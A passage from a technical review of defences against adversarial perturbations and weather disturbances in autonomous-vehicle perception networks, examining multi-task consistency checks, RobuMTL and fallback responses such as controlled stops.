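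The main objection to adversarial training is still the loss of accuracy on clean images. *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (2025) concludes from tests on vehicle detection, lane centring and traffic signs that this loss is large and the gain limited. It argues for fine-tuned vision-language models instead, whose performance fell by less than 8% on average under attacks that reduced the performance of conventional networks by 33% to 74%. However, the attacks came from earlier work on conventional networks, so part of the difference may reflect how poorly they transfer to vision-language models. Testing this would require attacks computed against the vision-language models themselves.

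### RobuMTL: protecting several tasks against weather

Rain, snow and sensor noise also disturb several outputs at once, and a defence against them can resemble a defence against attacks. *RobuMTL* gives a multi-task network a separate set of low-rank adaptations (LoRA) for each kind of disturbance. These are small corrections added to the network's large weight matrices. A full correction to a 768-by-768 matrix would take about 590,000 numbers, whereas a rank-8 correction is the product of two thin matrices with about 12,000 numbers in total.

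A small classifier with 48,742 parameters first looks at the image and gives each condition a score. The network then adds the corrections with the highest scores, weighted accordingly:

Θ̃ = Θ + (Σᵢ sᵢ · ΔΘᵢ) / (Σᵢ sᵢ).

Θ is the original weights, ΔΘᵢ is the correction for condition i, and sᵢ is the classifier's score for that condition. If the classifier scores rain 0.6 and noise 0.2, and the network uses only these two corrections, the rain correction counts for three-quarters and the noise correction for a quarter. Using one correction worked best for a single disturbance, and using all six (including one for clean images) worked best for mixtures.

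The main test uses PASCAL photographs with synthetic weather, blur and noise. The last column gives the average relative change over all four tasks, compared with four separate networks also trained on disturbed images.

| Network | Segmentation (mIoU) | Surface-normal error | Salient objects (mIoU) | Body parts (mIoU) | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate networks | 61.6 | 19.0 | 62.0 | 53.8 | 0 |
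| Ordinary multi-task network | 58.6 | 19.4 | 61.4 | 52.3 | −2.6% |
| RobuMTL | 63.1 | 18.5 | 62.8 | 53.8 | +1.5% |
| RobuMTL+ | 63.9 | 18.2 | 62.6 | 55.0 | +2.8% |

RobuMTL+, which also adapts the task heads to each condition, outperformed the separate networks on every task with 31 million parameters instead of 113 million. It processed 57 images per second, compared with 84 for the ordinary multi-task network. The abstract describes the 2.8% as a gain over the multi-task baseline, but in the table it is the gain over the separate networks. The gain over the multi-task baseline is 5.4 percentage points. The paper also reports gains of up to 44.4% for mixed conditions and 9.7% on the indoor dataset NYUD-v2.

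Training on disturbed images accounts for about three-fifths of RobuMTL+'s total gain over the multi-task network trained on clean images. Compared with separate networks trained only on clean images, the multi-task network scored −1.8% after clean training and +7.7% after training on disturbed images, while RobuMTL+ scored +13.5%.

Adapting a network while it drives seems to help less. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested seven planners under severe random noise, with one adaptation step before each plan. It reports an average recovery of 9.3%. This is apparently the share of the lost driving score that the planners regained, since no component of the score rose by more than 1.2 points. One planner recovered 30.0%, and the other six averaged 5.9%.

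We can infer little about adversarial perturbations from either result. Bad weather does not depend on the network's gradients, so a defence only has to work on average over the disturbances that are likely to occur, whereas an attacker looks for the worst one. Suppose a linear output depends on a million pixel values with weights of +1 or −1. Random changes of ±ε mostly cancel, and they typically shift the output by about 1,000ε because the shift grows with the square root of the number of pixels. An attacker who matches the sign of each change to its weight shifts the output by 1,000,000ε. A network that could withstand a hundred times the shift caused by random noise can therefore still fail against an adversarial perturbation of the same size as the noise.

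RobuMTL's classifier gives an attacker a new target. The classifier selects the corrections that the whole network uses, so a perturbation that causes it to misclassify a clear road as snowy would change the features for every task at once.

Developers could add another correction for a known universal perturbation, and the classifier might easily recognise the perturbation because it looks the same on every frame. The attacker would then compute a new one against the corrected network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' defence, which used a fixed pool of perturbations, failed in this way.

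## Detecting attacks by comparing the outputs of different tasks

Comparing the outputs of different tasks can reveal the errors an attack causes. If an object detector reports an empty road where a segmentation network outlines three cars, at least one of the two outputs is wrong. This check doesn't depend on which perturbation caused the error, whereas a classifier trained to recognise one perturbation may miss another.

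*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, a paper by Chen, Monteuuis and Petit of the chip maker Qualcomm, describes a check that compares the outputs of object detection and instance segmentation, which outlines each object separately. The check needs no training on attacked images, and a vehicle that already runs both networks can add it with little extra computation.

### Matching boxes with masks

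An instance segmentation network gives each object a mask, a class label and a box around the mask. The check matches this box with one from the object detector if the two have the same label and overlap enough, for example with an intersection over union above 50%. It then divides the number of matches by the number of objects that each network found:

C_det = matches / boxes from the detector

C_seg = matches / masks from the segmentation network.

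The consistency score is the harmonic mean of the two:

C = 2 · C_det · C_seg / (C_det + C_seg).

Suppose the detector finds 10 boxes and the segmentation network finds 8 masks, with 6 matching pairs. C_det is then 0.60, C_seg is 0.75 and C is 0.67. If C falls below a fixed threshold, the system treats the image as perturbed.

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two ratios, which helps detect attacks that add many false objects to one output. If the detector reports 90 extra boxes and the number of matches stays the same, C_det falls to 0.06 and C to 0.11, whereas an ordinary average would still be about 0.41.

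However, the score covers the whole image, so it changes little when one object is missing. Suppose both networks find the same 20 objects and an attack hides one pedestrian from the detector. The detector's 19 remaining boxes all match, and C is 0.97. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit mention 0.75 as a threshold high enough to cause false alarms on clean images. Even at 0.75, hiding one object would raise an alarm only in scenes with one or two objects, if the networks agree on everything else.

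The overlap rule is also lenient. If an attack shrinks a car's box to 70% of its true height, the box still overlaps the other network's box by 70% and counts as a match. A system that estimates distance from box height would place the car 43% too far away.

### Thirty pairs of networks

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit paired each of six detectors with each of five segmentation networks and tested the 30 pairs on 1,000 BDD100K images. They attacked one network at a time using PGD with a budget of 16/255 and computed a new perturbation for each image, so none of the perturbations is universal. The networks were separate, so the experiment does not cover heads that share an encoder.

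The area under the ROC curve measures how well the check detects attacks. The curve plots the share of attacked images that the check flags against the share of clean images that it flags by mistake, at every threshold. Guessing gives an area of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. All 30 pairs exceeded 85%, most exceeded 95%, and the best reached 99.9%.

This area is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image has a lower consistency score than a randomly chosen clean one. It summarises all thresholds, whereas a vehicle has to use one. Two checks with an area of 99.9% can therefore behave very differently on the road:

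- In the first, one attacked image in 1,000 scores higher than every clean image, and the rest score lower than every clean image. A suitable threshold catches 99.9% of attacked images without a false alarm.
- In the second, one clean image in 1,000 scores lower than every attacked image. Any threshold that catches an attack also flags 0.1% of clean images.

At 20 frames per second, a camera records 72,000 frames per hour, so the second check would raise at least 72 false alarms in an hour of ordinary driving. The test is too small to rule out false alarms at this rate, as was the test of AD², the detector that compares camera views and successive frames. Even with no false alarms on 1,000 clean images, the true rate could be about 0.3%, or 216 false alarms per hour.

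The vehicle could wait for several suspicious frames in a row before reacting, since a universal perturbation would be present throughout the wait. If false alarms were independent and occurred on 0.3% of frames, three in a row would start about once in 500 hours. But successive frames are nearly identical, and a reflective lorry that confuses one network may stay in view for seconds. The benefit of waiting therefore has to be measured on continuous video.

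The paper's conclusion describes 99.9% as a detection rate, and a comparison with another defence also reports a detection rate of 99.9%. Neither figure comes with a false-alarm rate, so the figures don't show how the check would perform at a usable threshold.

### Which networks fail together

An attack on a ResNet-50 detector did much more damage to a segmentation network with the same type of backbone than to one with a Transformer backbone. A backbone is the part of a network that extracts features, and it acts as the encoder. The table gives the mAP of three segmentation networks under attacks that targeted different detectors. Swin and PVT are Transformer backbones.

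| Attacked detector | Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Mask R-CNN, ResNet-101 | Mask2Former, Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 20.5 | 21.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 9.4 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 7.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin | 10.1 | 10.3 | 7.1 |
| RetinaNet, PVT | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 |

How well an attack transferred between networks depended more on the backbone than on the rest of the design. Mask R-CNN is an extension of Faster R-CNN, yet an attack on a Faster R-CNN with a Swin backbone left the ResNet-50 version of Mask R-CNN with half its accuracy. An attack on RetinaNet, a different kind of detector, left Mask R-CNN with almost no accuracy when the two networks had the same backbone.

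A shared backbone type did not always lead to such complete failure. The attack on the Swin detector left the Swin segmentation network with a third of its accuracy, but this attack was also less effective against its own target than the attacks on the ResNet detectors.

Transfer was weaker from segmentation to detection. Attacking the ResNet-50 Mask R-CNN lowered the ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN from 30.2 to 8.8 mAP, a 71% loss, whereas the detector attack caused a 92% loss in the segmentation network. In the OmniDet-derived network, segmentation attacks usually spread further than detection attacks. The two results do not contradict each other, because that network segmented the scene by class and its heads shared one encoder, but they are a reason not to assume that transfer is always stronger in the same direction.

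### Why two failing networks can still disagree

The check worked best for pairs of networks with similar designs and ResNet backbones, even though attacks transferred most easily between them and could ruin both outputs. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit found that the two networks made different errors on the same attacked images, reporting false objects that differed in number, label and size. For example, an attack on the ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN made it report far more objects, especially riders and motorcycles, than the matching Mask R-CNN did.

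Nothing in an attack on one network would make the other network's errors match. If the detector reports 40 boxes, the segmentation network reports 12 masks, and only 3 pairs match by chance, the agreement score C is 0.12. Similar networks tend to agree closely on clean images, so scores are much higher on clean images than on attacked ones.

Mixed pairs did worse. The paper attributes this to weaker transfer, which supposedly leaves the two outputs more consistent, but that cannot be the full explanation, because a broken output should also disagree with an intact one. In one mixed pair, identified from the published mAP values as the PVT RetinaNet and the ResNet-50 Mask R-CNN, attacking the detector lowered the consistency score from 0.91 to 0.10, and attacking the segmentation network lowered it to 0.06. Poor agreement on clean images probably explains more. Mask2Former predicts many nonexistent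 objects even without an attack, so its clean images already look suspicious.

The choice of backbones also affects how much the vehicle can still perceive after an alarm. When the attack targeted the ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN, the ResNet-50 Mask R-CNN kept 8% of its accuracy, while Mask2Former kept 45%. Comparing models with similar backbones may detect the attack more reliably, but using different backbones is more likely to leave the vehicle with some usable information.

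The check was also less reliable at a perturbation budget of 4/255 than at 16/255, but the weaker attack still lowered the ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN from 30.2 to 18.7 mAP. Intermediate-strength perturbations may therefore be the harder case, since they can do considerable damage while leaving many boxes and masks in agreement.

### An earlier check based on edges

In *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (2022), Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues compared segmentation with depth instead. A car's outline usually produces an edge in the segmentation, a jump in depth and a change of colour in the image, so the check can compare edges even though the two outputs have no objects to match. It extracts edges from all three and measures the structural similarity of each pair, patch by patch. It raises an alarm if at least two of the three similarities fall below their thresholds.

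The network had a shared ResNet-18 encoder, which makes this a more direct test of a multi-task network than the Qualcomm experiment. Klingner and colleagues also added a training loss to make the edges match more closely on clean images. They fixed the false-alarm rate at 5% and reported the share of disturbed images that the check detected. The strengths in the table are presumably on the 0-to-255 scale.

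| Disturbance and dataset | Strength 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, KITTI | 5% | 31% | 71% | 96% |
| Random noise, KITTI | 12% | 49% | 96% | 100% |
| PGD, Cityscapes | 37% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Random noise, Cityscapes | 49% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

On KITTI at strength 2, the check caught 5% of attacks, no better than chance because its false-alarm rate was also 5%. Klingner and colleagues acknowledge that PGD attacks at a strength of 4 or less can largely fool the network without raising an alarm. They suggest using adversarial training against small perturbations and the check against larger ones.

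The check was better at detecting random noise than PGD perturbations of the same strength, although random noise usually does less harm. An alarm therefore doesn't necessarily mean that someone is attacking the car or that its outputs are badly wrong.

A false-alarm rate of 5% would produce one false alarm per second at 20 frames per second, so this check was far from ready for a vehicle. Still, reporting detection at a fixed false-alarm rate is more informative than reporting an area under the curve, because it shows how many false alarms accompany a given detection rate. Comparing the outputs with the image also helps, because if an attack removes a pedestrian from both the segmentation and the depth map, the pedestrian's edges remain in the image. A distant pedestrian contributes few edges, however, and Klingner and colleagues warn that the check may miss local perturbations because it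 examines the image as a whole.

### When the wrong outputs agree

Agreement between two networks does not prove that either is correct. If an attack hides a pedestrian from both the detector and the segmentation network and changes nothing else, every remaining box can still have a matching mask, giving a perfect consistency score of 1.

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit tested two attacks that targeted both networks. The first, a joint attack, ruined both outputs but produced different errors in each, so the consistency scores remained low. The second, an adaptive attack, was also designed to make the errors agree. It raised the scores, though not to the level of clean images, and did slightly less damage than the joint attack. Under this attack, the check was less reliable but still distinguished most attacked images from clean ones.

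This result is encouraging, but the published mAP values show that the comparison used the mixed pair described above. The recommended pairs have similar backbones, which might make it easier for an attacker to coordinate their errors. The result is again given as an area under the curve, without a false-alarm rate.

The adaptive attack tried to disrupt objects throughout the image while keeping the two sets of errors consistent. This is harder than a dangerous attack needs to be. An attacker who wants to cause a collision may need to hide only one object, and the other objects, left intact, would keep the score high. Testing this would require measuring how often both networks miss the same pedestrian or vehicle without raising an alarm.

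Klingner and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, which evaded their check no more often than ordinary attacks did. This does not establish their conclusion that an attacker with full knowledge cannot evade the check, because a failed search does not prove that no successful perturbation exists. Their attack also optimised a smooth substitute for the edge comparison, since the actual comparison has no usable gradient for the segmentation edges.

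Neither team tested universal perturbations. Making two networks' errors agree should be harder across many images than on one, because the objects are in different places in each image. But a universal perturbation can add the same false structure to every image, as Mummadi and colleagues observed in road segmentation. If both networks output a vehicle at that location, the check will count the false vehicle as a match.

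Attackers can also confine the damage to chosen tasks. Guo and colleagues' stealthy attacks degraded one task on street scenes while keeping the others at their performance on clean images, even in adversarially trained networks. *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning* (Zhe, Nagaike and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks that degraded face and clothing classification tasks the attacker could not access, with limited effect on the visible tasks.

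A consistency check may easily catch an attack that damages one task if an intact task covers the same objects. It offers no protection if no other output measures the same thing. For example, a depth map cannot reveal that a network has misread the colour of a traffic light. The check would also not apply to UniAda's targets without additional networks, because these direct control networks output a steering angle and a speed command, which have no boxes or masks to compare.

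### What a vehicle can do after an alarm

An alarm signals that an output is unreliable but does not repair it. RobustDet, by contrast, is a detector designed to withstand attacks. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit report detection rates of 99.9% for their check and 19% for RobustDet, but the second figure is the share of attacked images on which RobustDet's output still agreed sufficiently with the true labels. Under attack, RobustDet kept an mAP of 6.2, while the ordinary detector used with the alarm fell to 0.18. On clean images, RobustDet was less accurate, with an mAP of 19.8 compared to the ordinary detector's 30.2.

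The Qualcomm team also drove a test car with a front camera towards a printed stop sign designed to fool the detector. At 25 and 20 metres, the detector failed but the segmentation network still found the sign. The check caught the disagreement but only logged an alert, so the test did not show how the car would respond.

From 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 3 m/s² needs 32 metres to stop, which is too far if the alarm comes at 25 metres. Braking at 6 m/s² takes 16 metres and leaves about 9 metres, or 0.6 seconds, to confirm the alarm. The car could instead act on the more cautious output and treat the sign as real, without having to decide whether it is under attack.

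*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a more complete set of responses. Its system compares several perception networks and can exclude one that disagrees with the majority. If the input appears to fall outside the networks' training data, the system can switch to a simpler method that groups lidar points and recognises objects by their size and shape. It can also call a remote operator or bring the car to a controlled stop.

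This system compares objects only within a safety zone, whose size depends on the car's speed, steering angle and braking distance. Mismatches outside the zone do not raise an alarm, which reduces needless alerts. A serious mismatch inside the zone raises an alarm even if all other objects match, so averaging over the image cannot hide a single missing pedestrian.

In a car-park test, Aslam and colleagues attached a poster of a car to a box on the road. The camera network classified it as a truck, the lidar network did not recognise a vehicle, and the test car made an emergency stop. With only two networks, the system could not settle the disagreement by majority vote. The tests show that disagreement can trigger a stop. They did not cover the switch to the simpler method or any adversarial perturbations, so they do not show that the car can keep driving safely after an attack.

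Stopping can also be risky. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) simulated the effects of lidar attacks by adding false obstacles to the perception output and removing real ones. On highways, false obstacles triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of runs, which increased the risk of a rear-end collision. In nearly three-quarters of those cases, the false obstacle lasted less than 0.3 seconds.

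Requiring an obstacle to persist before the vehicle brakes is therefore a sensible safeguard, and Ganiuly and colleagues report that their safeguards reduced false emergency braking. But when the vehicle ahead disappeared from the perception output for more than 0.4 seconds, or eight frames at 20 frames per second, 27.3% of highway runs ended in a collision. A consistency check that waits much longer than that for confirmation may raise its alarm too late.

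International rules also call for driverless vehicles to have a fallback. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations body adopted the first such regulation on 24 June 2026. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a vendor's summary of the rules, a vehicle that depends on a person to take over must bring itself to a safe and controlled state if that person does not respond. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must monitor performance continuously after deployment. As part of that monitoring, they could run a consistency check in the background and measure its false-alarm rate over many hours of driving before connecting the check to the brakes.

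A controlled stop still depends on perception. A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) that brakes at 3 m/s² needs 10 seconds and 150 metres to stop. Its camera delivers 200 more frames in that time, and a universal perturbation added to the camera's output would affect all of them. While braking, the car has to stay in its lane or find space at the roadside, and a camera-only car has to do this with images from the same camera that triggered the alarm.

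Lidar, radar or a stored map could help if the attack has not affected them. A remote operator might also recognise the road in an image that misleads the networks, because small perturbations are hard for people to see, but would need time to take over. Without another source of information, a car in a tunnel, in the middle of a junction or just ahead of a heavy lorry may have no safe response to the alarm.
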